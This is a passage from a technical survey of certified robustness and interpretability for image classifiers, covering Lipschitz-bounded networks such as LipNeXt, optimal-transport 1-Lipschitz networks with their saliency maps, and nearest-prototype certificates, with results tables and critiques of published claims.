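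In an ordinary network this bound is usually far too high, because it assumes that every layer amplifies a change as much as it can. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound is 100, but the two layers together return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs in a row, the bound is 10²⁰ and the true constant is still 1.

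Activations can add to the problem. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give the example of y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). The bound is a million, but z is always zero. They cite published measurements in which the bound was too high by factors of 100 to more than 10²⁰. A bound that is 100 times too high makes the certified radius 100 times too small.

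Kuang and colleagues nevertheless think that researchers have dismissed the product too quickly. In a ReLU network, halving the weights and bias leading into a unit and doubling the weights leading out of it leaves every output unchanged but may change the bound. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, searching for the best such rescaling took 31 seconds and lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94. An optimisation method that needs much more computation reached 17.88 in almost five minutes. They also trained networks with sine and cosine activations while keeping the product below a set limit. At most of the limits they tested, these networks had a lower classification loss than several specialised designs. The product seems to be useless mainly for networks that were trained without controlling it.

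### Layers that preserve length

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length. All its singular values equal 1, so it stretches no direction more than another, and the product of the largest singular values over any number of orthogonal layers is exactly 1. Orthogonal matrices are difficult to train because an ordinary gradient step changes each weight separately, and the matrix stops being orthogonal.

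Most earlier designs train an unconstrained matrix θ by gradient descent and calculate the layer's weights from it. In the table, A = θ − θᵀ, so Aᵀ = −A, and I is the identity matrix.

| Design | How the layer uses θ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | Takes the matrix exponential of A, as a truncated series | Orthogonal, apart from truncation error |
| Cayley | Computes (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Orthogonal |
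| BRONet | Computes the reflection I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Orthogonal |
| AOL | Divides each column of θ by a number large enough to keep the constant at or below 1 | Nearly orthogonal after training |
| SLL | Subtracts a rescaled ReLU term from the layer's input | Nearly orthogonal after training |

These calculations are part of the network, so they run in every forward and backward pass during training. They require more computation for convolutions, the usual layers for images. Cayley and BRONet transform the image features into spatial frequencies, where a convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, and then transform the result back.

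*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) introduced LiResNet, the first network with fast deterministic robustness certificates on ImageNet. Its training method estimates the Lipschitz constant of each block of layers and adds a penalty to the loss when the product of these constants is large.

### How LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal

LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrices themselves and changes them only by rotating them. In two dimensions, a rotation matrix has four entries but only one free quantity, its angle. Ordinary gradient descent would alter the four entries independently, so the result would generally not be a rotation. LipNeXt instead uses the gradient to choose a small rotation and multiplies the matrix by it, which always gives another rotation.

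For larger matrices, it first removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality. What remains gives a matrix A that equals minus its own transpose, and the update is

X_new = X · exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Computing the full exponential is slow, but large networks train with small steps, so A is small and a few terms of its power series are enough. LipNeXt stops at A²/2 when the norm of A is below 0.05, adds one or two more terms for larger steps, and computes the full exponential only when the norm is 1 or more. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

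Truncation makes each update stretch vectors slightly. For a turn of 0.03 radians in two dimensions, stopping at A²/2 lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million. Ten thousand such updates would lengthen them by 0.1%, and the stretches from all the matrices in the network would multiply, so a certificate that assumed L = 1 would be too large. LipNeXt therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

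LipNeXt also stabilises training with a standard method that periodically moves the weights halfway back to an earlier state. The average of two rotations is not a rotation, so LipNeXt starts from the earlier matrix and applies half of the rotation accumulated since then. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by up to 1.6 points without the end-of-pass correction and by up to 1.0 point without the halfway step.

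### Shifts in place of convolutions

Inside LipNeXt, an image is a grid of cells, and each cell holds a list of features called channels. The network passes the grid through a series of blocks, 32 in the main models. Each block works as follows:

1. Add a learned number to each cell that marks its position.
2. Rotate the channels of every cell with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift some of the channels to neighbouring cells.
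4. Undo the rotation with Rᵀ.
5. Rotate the channels with another orthogonal matrix M and add a fixed offset.
6. Apply the activation.

The additions move all inputs equally, so the distances between them stay the same. The rotations and the shift also preserve distances, and the activation can only reduce them, so no block magnifies a change in its input.

The shift is the only step that carries information between cells. In the main models, it moves one sixteenth of the channels one cell to the left, another sixteenth to the right, another up and another down. The other three quarters stay in place. Values that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the opposite side, so the shift only rearranges values and has no weights to learn. Vision transformers use attention to carry information between cells, but ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies the input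 by weights that depend on the input. *LipShiFT* (2025) had already replaced attention with a shift in a smaller certified network.

Hu and colleagues support this choice with a theorem about convolutions that process one channel at a time and wrap around at the edges. According to the theorem, such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel, the small grid of weights that it slides over the image, has exactly one non-zero weight, which must be 1 or −1. The convolution then shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips the sign of its values.

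The theorem needs one more condition, because its proof assumes without justification that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds with equality. On a ring of three cells, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) is a counterexample because it preserves every distance with three non-zero weights. The theorem is true if the grid is at least 2k − 1 cells wide for a kernel of width k, as grids of ordinary size are. A convolution that preserves distances must give perpendicular responses to two images that each have a single lit cell, in different positions. If the kernel had several non-zero weights, some placement of the lit cells would make the two responses overlap in exactly one cell, so they would not be perpendicular. The theorem does not apply to convolutions that mix channels, and designs such as Cayley and BRONet preserve length with larger kernels.

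On CIFAR-10, removing the shift lowers clean accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the cells cannot exchange information before the final pooling. Shifting all the channels gives 79.0%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network then loses information about where features were.

### Activation, pooling and margins

LipNeXt's activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a share β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. This preserves the size of every value, whereas ReLU replaces negative values with 0. With β = 1/2 and a rotation before and after it, β-Abs is equivalent to MinMax, an earlier activation that sorts values in pairs. LipNeXt uses β = 3/4, which gives a certified accuracy of 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, compared with 72.7% for MinMax. Hu and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varies between training runs, so a difference this small may be due to chance.

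After the last block, the network reduces each channel to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all the cells. For example, a channel with values of 3 and 4 in two cells and 0 elsewhere gives 5. This ℓ2 pooling also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and it preserves the strength of a feature that appears in only one cell. Averaging over 64 cells, rescaled to have the same constant, would reduce such a feature to an eighth of its strength.

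A 1-Lipschitz network can still have margins close to zero, so none of these parts ensures a useful radius. To widen the margins, LipNeXt trains with EMMA, a loss introduced with LiResNet. EMMA raises the scores of the incorrect classes during training, as if an attacker had already made a damaging change, so the loss is low only when the correct class leads by a wide margin. Certifying a radius of 36/255 with L = 1 requires a margin of 0.20. LipNeXt trains for up to 1.5 times the test radius, which requires a margin of up to 0.30.

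### Results on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained separate models for the two radii, so the 57.0% clean accuracy and the 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 come from different networks. All figures are percentages, and "synthetic" means the training set included generated images.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic | Clean (36/255 model) | Certified at 36/255 | Clean (radius-1 model) | Certified at 1 |
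|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0 | 38.3 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues report a three-point improvement at radius 36/255. Compared with BRONet trained on synthetic images, the improvement is half a point, and LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters. However, LipNeXt was trained without synthetic images, and its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. The improvement at radius 1 is larger, at 8.2 points, but the only other network in that comparison is a LiResNet with 51 million parameters.

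The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt is still practical to train. On eight H100 graphics cards, each pass through the data takes 8.9 minutes, compared with 10.5 for BRONet. LipNeXt can use fast 16-bit arithmetic, whereas BRONet's frequency calculations need complex numbers at higher precision and LiResNet sometimes overflowed at 16 bits.

Hu and colleagues tested how model size affects certified accuracy at radius 1 on 400 ImageNet classes. With 32 blocks, widening the network from 1,024 to 2,048 and then 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2% and then 30.0%. Each doubling of the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Adding depth helped less; with 2,048 channels, certified accuracy rose from 26.2% at 32 blocks to 26.9% at 64, then slipped to 26.8% at 128. The claim that larger models keep improving therefore holds for width but not for depth.

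Other work from 2026 has different goals. Chiron and colleagues adjust L after each pass through the training data until the network's confidence matches its accuracy, and report competitive results on CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines Lipschitz-bounded layers with randomness to narrow the gap between ℓ2 certificates and resistance to ℓ∞ attacks. As of October 2026, LipNeXt's ImageNet results still appear to be the best for deterministic certificates.

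### Robust overfitting and synthetic data

On CIFAR-10, without synthetic images, the designs compare as follows:

| Network | Parameters | Clean (%) | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
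| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

Hu and colleagues write that only AOL does better than LipNeXt, at a radius of 108/255, but SLL also does better at that radius. Both methods have much lower clean accuracy than LipNeXt.

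The larger LipNeXt is more accurate than the smaller one on unaltered images but less accurate at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to robust overfitting, in which a large network can achieve wide margins on a small training set but not on new images. The remedy is more data, which diffusion models can generate.

With generated images added to the training set, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt reaches 88.2% clean accuracy and certifies 79.2%, 68.0% and 54.9% at the three radii. Doubling the model's size raises these figures to 92.7%, 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8%. But BRONet's layers benefit just as much from generated images, and a 68-million-parameter network that uses them certifies 54.5% at 108/255. At that radius, the extra data adds 11.6 points to the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, while replacing the BRONet network with that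 model adds only 0.4.

More data will not bring such gains indefinitely. Brau and colleagues cite measurements by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10, where each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Each further gain of that size therefore needs twice as many images as the last.

### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates

Smoothing certificates also rest on a Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues point out that if p is a class's vote share after smoothing with noise of standard deviation σ, then Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ whatever the base network. The difference in Φ⁻¹(p) between two classes can therefore change by at most 2‖δ‖/σ, and dividing that difference by 2/σ gives exactly the smoothing radius. In both methods, the radius is a margin divided by the fastest rate at which it can shrink. Unlike LipNeXt, which calculates its margin directly,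 smoothing has to estimate the margin from samples.

Sampling for the standard smoothing algorithm takes about two minutes per ImageNet image. A Lipschitz-bounded network produces the radius along with the answer, so it can certify every image it receives, including in live use.

Hu and colleagues also argue that a failure rate of 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses and that a lower rate requires many more noisy copies. This objection is weaker than the one about computation. If the vote is unanimous, doubling the number of copies reduces the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million without shortening the radius. Deterministic certificates also depend on an assumption, because the theorem is about exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the rounding in real computers.

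Smoothing certifies many more ImageNet images than LipNeXt does. At radius 1, smoothing with a diffusion denoiser certifies 52.4%, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. Researchers usually evaluate smoothing on at most 1,000 test images, but the resulting sampling error of a few points is too small to explain this difference. The methods are much closer on CIFAR-10, where the best LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at radius 0.42 and diffusion-denoised smoothing certifies 57.0% at radius 0.5.

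### A bounded network is not a readable one

Hu and colleagues justify LipNeXt by its accuracy and certificates and make no claim about interpretability. The certified radius depends on two scores and a constant, so it contains no information about which pixels produced the scores. The network's internal calculation is also hard to follow. Every block mixes all the channels, so no channel has to correspond to a feature a person could name, and the final pooling discards the position of whatever the network detected.

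When L = 1, the bound keeps the length of the margin's gradient at or below √2, which limits the overall strength of a saliency map made from it. But the map can still highlight any pixels and change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. For example, dividing the earlier score, max(3a + b, a + 3b), by √10 lowers its Lipschitz constant to 1 but doesn't remove the abrupt switch in its gradient. Any improvement in the saliency maps of 1-Lipschitz networks would have to come from something besides the bound, such as a training loss based on optimal transport.

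## Optimal-transport networks and their saliency maps

In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2022), Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues train 1-Lipschitz networks with a loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. If training reached the exact optimum on well-separated classes, a two-class network's score would give the distance to the decision boundary, and the score's gradient would give the direction. The certificate and the explanation would then come from the same function, as they do in a linear classifier.

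### Moving one class onto the other

Each image of class A can be pictured as a heap of sand and each image of class B as a hole, with the heaps and holes equal in total volume. A transport plan is a choice of how much sand to move from each heap to each hole. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the classes is the smallest average distance that the sand can travel under any such plan.

Suppose that class A consists of the points (0, 3) and (10, 4), and class B of (0, 0) and (10, 0). Moving each A point straight down to the B point below it covers distances of 3 and 4, an average of 3.5. Moving each A point to the other B point covers about 10.6 on average. The distance between the classes is the smaller average, 3.5.

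Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality gives the same number without a transport plan. The number is the largest gap that any function f with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can have between its average over class A and its average over class B. In the example, f can be the second coordinate, which averages 3.5 on A and 0 on B. Along each route, f falls by exactly the distance travelled, and its gradient points back along the route. A 1-Lipschitz network can serve as f, so training only has to widen the gap between the two averages.

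### The loss

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020) found in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* that training on this gap alone produces a poor classifier, even on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. To see why, suppose that 60% of class A lies at 1 on a line and 40% at 3, while class B is split equally between 2 and 4.

| | Score at 1 (A) | At 2 (B) | At 3 (A) | At 4 (B) | Gap between averages |
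|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling function | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 1.2 |
| Separating function | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The falling function has the larger gap, but if the classes are equally common, every threshold on it misclassifies at least 20% of the images. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Pay attention to your loss* that in the worst case such a classifier is barely better than guessing, even when the classes do not overlap.

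The 2020 design therefore adds a hinge term. With y = +1 for class A and y = −1 for class B, the full loss is

L(f) = mean of f over B − mean of f over A + λ · mean of max(0, m − y·f(x)),

and the sign of f(x) gives the answer. The first two terms are the gap with its sign reversed, so a wide gap lowers the loss. The hinge term adds a penalty for each image whose score is not at least m on the correct side of zero, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. With m = 0.5, it adds 0.4λ to the loss of the falling function and nothing to that of the separating one, which therefore has the lower loss whenever λ exceeds 0.5.

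The networks keep their weight matrices close to orthogonal and use the MinMax activation, so they resemble other 1-Lipschitz designs in everything but the loss.

### One step to the boundary

At the exact optimum, the transport plan pairs an image x of class A with a partner z of class B, and f falls between them by the full distance from x to z. A 1-Lipschitz function can do this only by falling at a slope of 1 along the whole straight line. The gradient at x therefore has length 1 and points directly away from z, which gives the first result:

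z = x − t∇f(x), where t is the distance between x and z.

If f classifies both images correctly, it crosses zero somewhere on this line. Because the slope is 1, the crossing is at a distance of f(x), at the point

x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x).

No boundary point can be closer, since f cannot fall by f(x) over a shorter distance. The step therefore leads to the nearest adversarial example, and |f(x)| is the exact distance to it rather than only a lower bound. The step is also a counterfactual explanation, because it moves the image towards a member of the other class. For an image of class B, f(x) is negative, so the same formula moves the image up the gradient.

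The linear classifier s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 has this property after dividing its score by 5, the length of its weight vector. At (3, 1), the new score is 1.6 and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8). The step leads to (3 − 0.96, 1 − 1.28) = (2.04, −0.28), the nearest boundary point found earlier.

Brau and colleagues use the term "signed distance classifier" for a classifier whose score equals the distance to its boundary. Optimal transport is only one way to build such a classifier. Béthune and colleagues prove that practically any two-class classifier has a 1-Lipschitz counterpart that gives the same answers and has a slope of 1 almost everywhere. Even a fragile network whose nearest adversarial examples look like noise has such a counterpart. The counterpart would have exact certificates and one-step counterfactuals, but the counterfactuals would still look like noise, because whether people can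 read them depends on where the boundary lies.

The transport plan helps because the partner z is a real image. But this also makes the saliency map, at the exact optimum, just the difference between two images, rescaled to length 1. If a dog on grass is paired with a cat on a sofa, the map marks the grass and the sofa as well as the animals.

### When the result holds

The boundary result requires an exact optimum that makes no errors. Serrurier and colleagues assume that images of different classes are at least a distance ε apart and that m is below 2ε. This limit is too high, because a 1-Lipschitz function can equal m at one point and −m at another only if the points are at least 2m apart. So m should be at most ε/2, as in the 2020 version of the theorem. In the example on the line, where ε is 1, a function that falls steadily from 1.5 to −1.5 misclassifies 45% of the images, yet with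 m = 1.5 it has a lower loss than any function without errors.

The weight λ must also be large enough, a condition that neither paper states. With m = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the falling function in the table still has a lower loss than every error-free function.

Serrurier and colleagues tested the formula on two concentric snowflake shapes in the plane, where the steps landed on the boundary. Their experiments suggested that the formula probably also holds when the classes overlap. According to the 2020 paper, the nearest adversarial example for a real image lies roughly along the gradient, at a distance of |f(x)| times a factor that varies between images and is at least 1. The certificate is therefore still valid for real images but may not be exact.

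With more than two classes, the network has one 1-Lipschitz score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is no longer where a score reaches zero, so |f(x)| is no longer a certificate, as Béthune and colleagues point out. The valid radius is half the margin between the top two scores, rather than the margin divided by √2, because the Lipschitz bound of 1 applies to each score separately. For scores of 0.30 and 0.26, the radius is 0.02. The nearest adversarial example depends on the gradients of both scores, but a saliency map for the winning class uses only the gradient of that class's score.

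### Accuracy and cost

The optimal-transport networks match the accuracy of ordinary networks on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, at about 88.5%. They are less accurate at telling cats from dogs, with 96% against 98% for ordinary networks, and on ImageNet, with 67% against 75%. An ImageNet model twice as large, with 50 million parameters, reaches 70%. Training takes three to six times as long as for an ordinary network, but classifying an image takes about the same time.

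On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Serrurier and colleagues report the main explanation scores for the label "mustache". Their network detects 86% of the moustaches, compared with 47% for the ordinary network. But it also wrongly detects a moustache on 24% of the faces without one, compared with 1% for the ordinary network. The explanation scores for CelebA therefore compare two classifiers that make very different mistakes.

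### Fidelity and stability scores

A fidelity score measures whether the pixels that a map marks as important affect the class score. The test replaces random groups of image regions, a fifth of the image at a time, with either noise or zeros. The fidelity score is the correlation between the total importance of the replaced regions and the drop in the class score, so a perfect map would score 1.

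The stability test draws random images close to the original and compares the order in which their maps rank the pixels. The result is 1 minus the rank correlation, so lower is better. Both tests give the following results for plain saliency maps, with the optimal-transport network first and the ordinary network second:

| Dataset | Fidelity, noise | Fidelity, zeros | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
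| FashionMNIST | 0.156 / −0.001 | 0.246 / 0.034 | 0.59 / 0.91 |
| CelebA | 0.244 / 0.052 | 0.325 / 0.082 | 0.51 / 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 / 0.080 | 0.121 / 0.079 | 0.58 / 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 / 0.004 | 0.147 / 0.049 | 0.60 / 0.74 |

The optimal-transport network does better in every row, and its plain saliency map has a higher fidelity than any of the five explanation methods achieves on the ordinary network. But for cats and dogs, the advantage with noise is only 0.011. All the correlations are also weak. A fidelity of 0.24 means the map accounts for about 6% of the variation in the score drops, and an instability of 0.60 on ImageNet means the maps of neighbouring images have a rank correlation of only 0.40. The neighbours are chosen at random, so an attacker could probably find one whose map differs much more.

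The comparison is sometimes reversed for other explanation methods. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using a network's last convolutional layer, scores 0.029 on the ImageNet optimal-transport network and 0.046 on the ordinary one with noise. With zeros, the scores are 0.048 and 0.068. Another test, on CelebA, starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first. In this test, the plain saliency map ranks last of six methods on the optimal-transport network.

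Serrurier and colleagues also argue that their networks do not need SmoothGrad, because averaging over noisy copies barely changes the map. Results on the small datasets support this. On FashionMNIST, the distance between the plain and SmoothGrad maps is about a tenth of that for the ordinary network. On ImageNet, the distances for the two networks are nearly equal (3.7 × 10⁻⁸ and 4.3 × 10⁻⁸), so they provide little evidence about the effect of the loss. Fidelity on ImageNet also differs greatly between the two maps, at 0.240 for the plain map and 0.001 for SmoothGrad.

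The choice of replacement value can reverse a ranking. On the FashionMNIST optimal-transport network, Grad-CAM is the best of five methods when the replacement is noise and the worst when it is zero. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, rises from fourth place with noise (a score of −0.005) to first with zeros (0.543). Part of this rise is probably automatic, because the background in FashionMNIST is black. Integrated gradients normally gives the background no importance, and replacing black with zero changes nothing.

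Replacing a fifth of a photograph also creates a picture unlike those in the training set, so a score may drop because the picture is unusual and not because evidence was removed. Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement value can distort such metrics, and they suspect that the distortion is greater for 1-Lipschitz networks. They also acknowledge that no conclusive evidence links these metrics to how well people understand an explanation.

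None of these experiments includes a 1-Lipschitz network trained with an ordinary loss, so they cannot separate the effect of optimal transport from that of the Lipschitz bound. An earlier study by Fel and colleagues, which Serrurier and colleagues cite, reported better explanation scores for 1-Lipschitz networks trained without the optimal-transport loss, so the bound may account for some of the improvement.

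### Agreement with human attention

The ClickMe dataset records which parts people consider important in about 200,000 ImageNet images. Serrurier and colleagues used it to compare their networks' saliency maps with those of more than a hundred other networks. The alignment score is the rank correlation between a network's map and the human one, divided by the agreement between people, so a score of 1 means the network's map matches human judgements as closely as people's judgements match each other.

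| ImageNet network | Accuracy (%) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 0.33 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 74.8 | 0.33 |
| VGG16 | 71.3 | 0.35 |
| Harmonized ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 0.44 |
| Optimal-transport network | 67.0 | 0.54 |
| Larger optimal-transport network | 70.0 | 0.57 |

The paper's strongest result is that the optimal-transport networks' saliency maps match human attention maps more closely than the harmonized network's do, even though only the harmonized network was trained on them. The larger model improves both accuracy and alignment.

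Serrurier and colleagues conclude that their networks rely less on spurious correlations, such as the one between dogs and grassy backgrounds. The ClickMe results alone cannot establish this, because ClickMe measures whether a saliency map is plausible, not whether it is faithful. The fidelity score is closer to a test of faithfulness, and on ImageNet it is 0.24 at best.

The theorem does not readily explain the result either. At the exact optimum, a map would mark all the differences between a photograph and its partner, including those in the background, unless the other class contained a very similar scene. Maps that concentrate on the object suggest that the trained networks are far from this optimum or that something else makes their gradients readable.

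### Robust training and readable gradients in general

Researchers had already linked robustness to readable gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez reported in 2018 that penalising large input gradients during training improved robustness and interpretability. In the same year, Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to follow features that people recognise. Etmann and colleagues argued in 2019 that a saliency map resembles its image more closely as the image's distance to the decision boundary grows. This relationship is exact for linear models and weaker for deep networks.

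BlockMNIST tests saliency maps against a known right answer. Each image contains a handwritten digit and a second block with a meaningless mark, so a good map should leave the second block empty. For an ordinary network, 43.8% of the most important 2.5% of pixels fall in that block, compared with under 1% for an adversarially trained network and for an optimal-transport network. Among the top 30% of pixels, the share is 48.4% for the ordinary network, 29.9% for the adversarially trained one and 32.9% for the optimal-transport one. The optimal-transport maps are slightly worse than those from adversarial training when the count includes the top 20% of pixels or more, although Serrurier and colleagues write that theirs are better. Most of the benefit on this test seems to come from robustness in general.

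The ClickMe table appears to contradict this, since adversarial training leaves the alignment of ResNet-50 at 0.33, but it may not be a fair test of strong robustness. The adversarially trained model lost only about one point of clean accuracy, which is unusually little for ImageNet, so it was probably trained against only very small changes to the images.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the argument for optimal-transport networks again with the same illustrations, so it does not count as an independent replication.

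### The counterfactual pictures

Serrurier and colleagues illustrate their counterfactuals by moving an image along its gradient. On CelebA, closed mouths open and faces gain moustaches or hats. On FashionMNIST, one kind of garment takes on the shape of another. These changes are recognisable, whereas an ordinary network would be expected to produce speckle.

These pictures go well beyond the nearest counterfactuals, however. In theory, a step of f(x)∇f(x) reaches the boundary, but the pictures of mouths use a step ten times as long, and those of moustaches use steps up to twenty times as long. The longer steps make the direction visible, but they do not show that the smallest change that alters the answer would mean anything to a person.

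Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge that the method produces no significant counterfactuals on ImageNet. They suggest that a transport plan between every pair of a thousand classes may be too hard to define. The geometry of the plan may also contribute, because moving in a straight line from one photograph to another fades the first out while fading the second in. With centred faces, the midpoint may show a half-open mouth, but with photographs that differ in pose and background, it shows two superimposed scenes.

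### How the loss decides what the network can certify

Rescaling its scores can give any ordinary network a Lipschitz bound of 1, so the bound alone does not determine how accurate or robust a network is. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network with the hinge-regularised loss on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. It memorised 99.8% of the labels and had certificates at radius 36/255 for 91% of the training images, but its accuracy on new images was 1%.

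What matters is how strongly the loss rewards wide margins. Béthune and colleagues demonstrate this with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, after multiplying the scores by a temperature τ. At τ = 100, a two-class score of 0.05 already counts as 99.3% confidence, so training has little reason to widen the margin. At τ = 1, the same score counts as 51%. They trained one small CIFAR-10 architecture at several temperatures and measured both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack:

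| τ | Clean (%) | Certified at 36/255 | Under attack at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 52.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 13.1 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 53.5 | 23.1 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 48.2 | 29.3 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 29.7 |

All five networks satisfy the same bound. As τ falls from 8 to 0.25, clean accuracy drops by 22 points and certified accuracy at the largest radius rises from 2% to about 30%. The certificates also become tighter, with the gap between attacked and certified accuracy at 36/255 shrinking from about 22 points to 2.5.

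In the hinge-regularised loss, a small λ favours the gap between the averages and thus large margins, while a large λ with a small m favours accuracy. On ImageNet, Serrurier and colleagues used λ = 500 and m = 0.05, which strongly favours accuracy. An image that just meets the target margin m scores 0.05 for its own class and −0.05 for a rival class, so its certified radius is 0.05, about a third of 36/255. They state that they did not rescale the ImageNet pixels to between 0 and 1. If the pixel values ranged from 0 to 255, as is usual, the radius would be only 0.0002 on the 0-to-1 scale. Margins can exceed the target, but with λ at 500 the loss rewards this only weakly.

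The paper reports no certified accuracy for ImageNet or any other dataset. The optimal-transport network's 70% clean accuracy is well above LipNeXt's 57%. However, LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of the images at a radius of 36/255, and the published results don't show whether the optimal-transport network certifies 40% or almost none.

A certificate would also require a reliable Lipschitz constant. For convolutions, the 2020 design divides the weights by an estimated factor, which Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge is not a strict upper bound. For a 3-by-3 kernel on a 7-by-7 grid, the estimate is 2.71, but the value safe for every input is 3, so a layer could magnify a change by up to about 10%. The 2022 networks use the same library. Later versions of it may have corrected this, since Béthune and colleagues, who also use it, describe its layers as guaranteed to respect the bound.

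The high ClickMe scores come from the ImageNet networks trained with the small margin. Serrurier and colleagues did not test whether the saliency maps of a network with useful certified radii would match human importance maps equally well.

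## Prototype and concept-based classifiers

In nearest-prototype classifiers and concept bottleneck models, the explanation is a step in computing the prediction, whereas researchers compute a saliency map afterwards. A nearest-prototype classifier gives an image the class of the closest stored prototype. If it measures distances between raw pixels, those distances also give a robustness certificate. Concept bottleneck models have no certificate of their own, so researchers have added one by smoothing.

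### A certificate from two distances

Suppose that the nearest prototype of the image's own class is 4 away and the nearest prototype of any other class is 6 away. By the triangle inequality, a change of length r takes the image at most r further from its own prototype and at most r closer to any other. The gap of 2 shrinks by at most 2r, so the answer stays the same for every change shorter than 1. In general, if a is the distance to the nearest own-class prototype and b the distance to the nearest other, the certified radius is

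R = (b − a)/2.

Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, proved this bound for every distance based on a seminorm, which is like a norm but may give some non-zero changes a length of zero. The classifier already computes a and b to classify the input, so calculating the certificate takes only one subtraction and one division. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, showed that the proof requires only the triangle inequality, so the bound also holds for distances that do not come from a seminorm.

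Saralajew and colleagues describe the bound as tight, meaning that some arrangements of prototypes attain it. In the example, this happens when the image lies on the straight line between the two prototypes, which are then 10 apart. Moving the image by 1 towards the other prototype puts it 5 from both. In most other arrangements, the boundary is further from the image than the bound.

For the ℓ2 norm, the exact distance to the boundary between two prototypes has a simple formula. The boundary consists of all points equally far from both, which form a flat surface halfway between them. Let D be the distance between the prototypes. When the image moves a length t parallel to the line from its own prototype to the other, the difference b² − a² falls by exactly 2tD. It reaches zero at

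t = (b² − a²)/(2D),

which is (36 − 16)/(2D) = 10/D in the example. If the prototypes are 10 apart, this gives 1 again. If they are 5 apart, it gives 2. The smallest possible value of D is 2, with the image on the far side of its own prototype, and the boundary is then 5 away.

A class usually has several prototypes, so an image that crosses one of these boundaries may still be closest to a different prototype of its own class. The exact radius is the distance from the image to the nearest point that is closer to some rival prototype than to every prototype of the image's own class. Voráček and Hein compute it by solving a quadratic program (a standard optimisation problem) for each rival that a faster bound cannot rule out. They also exclude points with pixel values outside the range 0 to 1, which no image can have.

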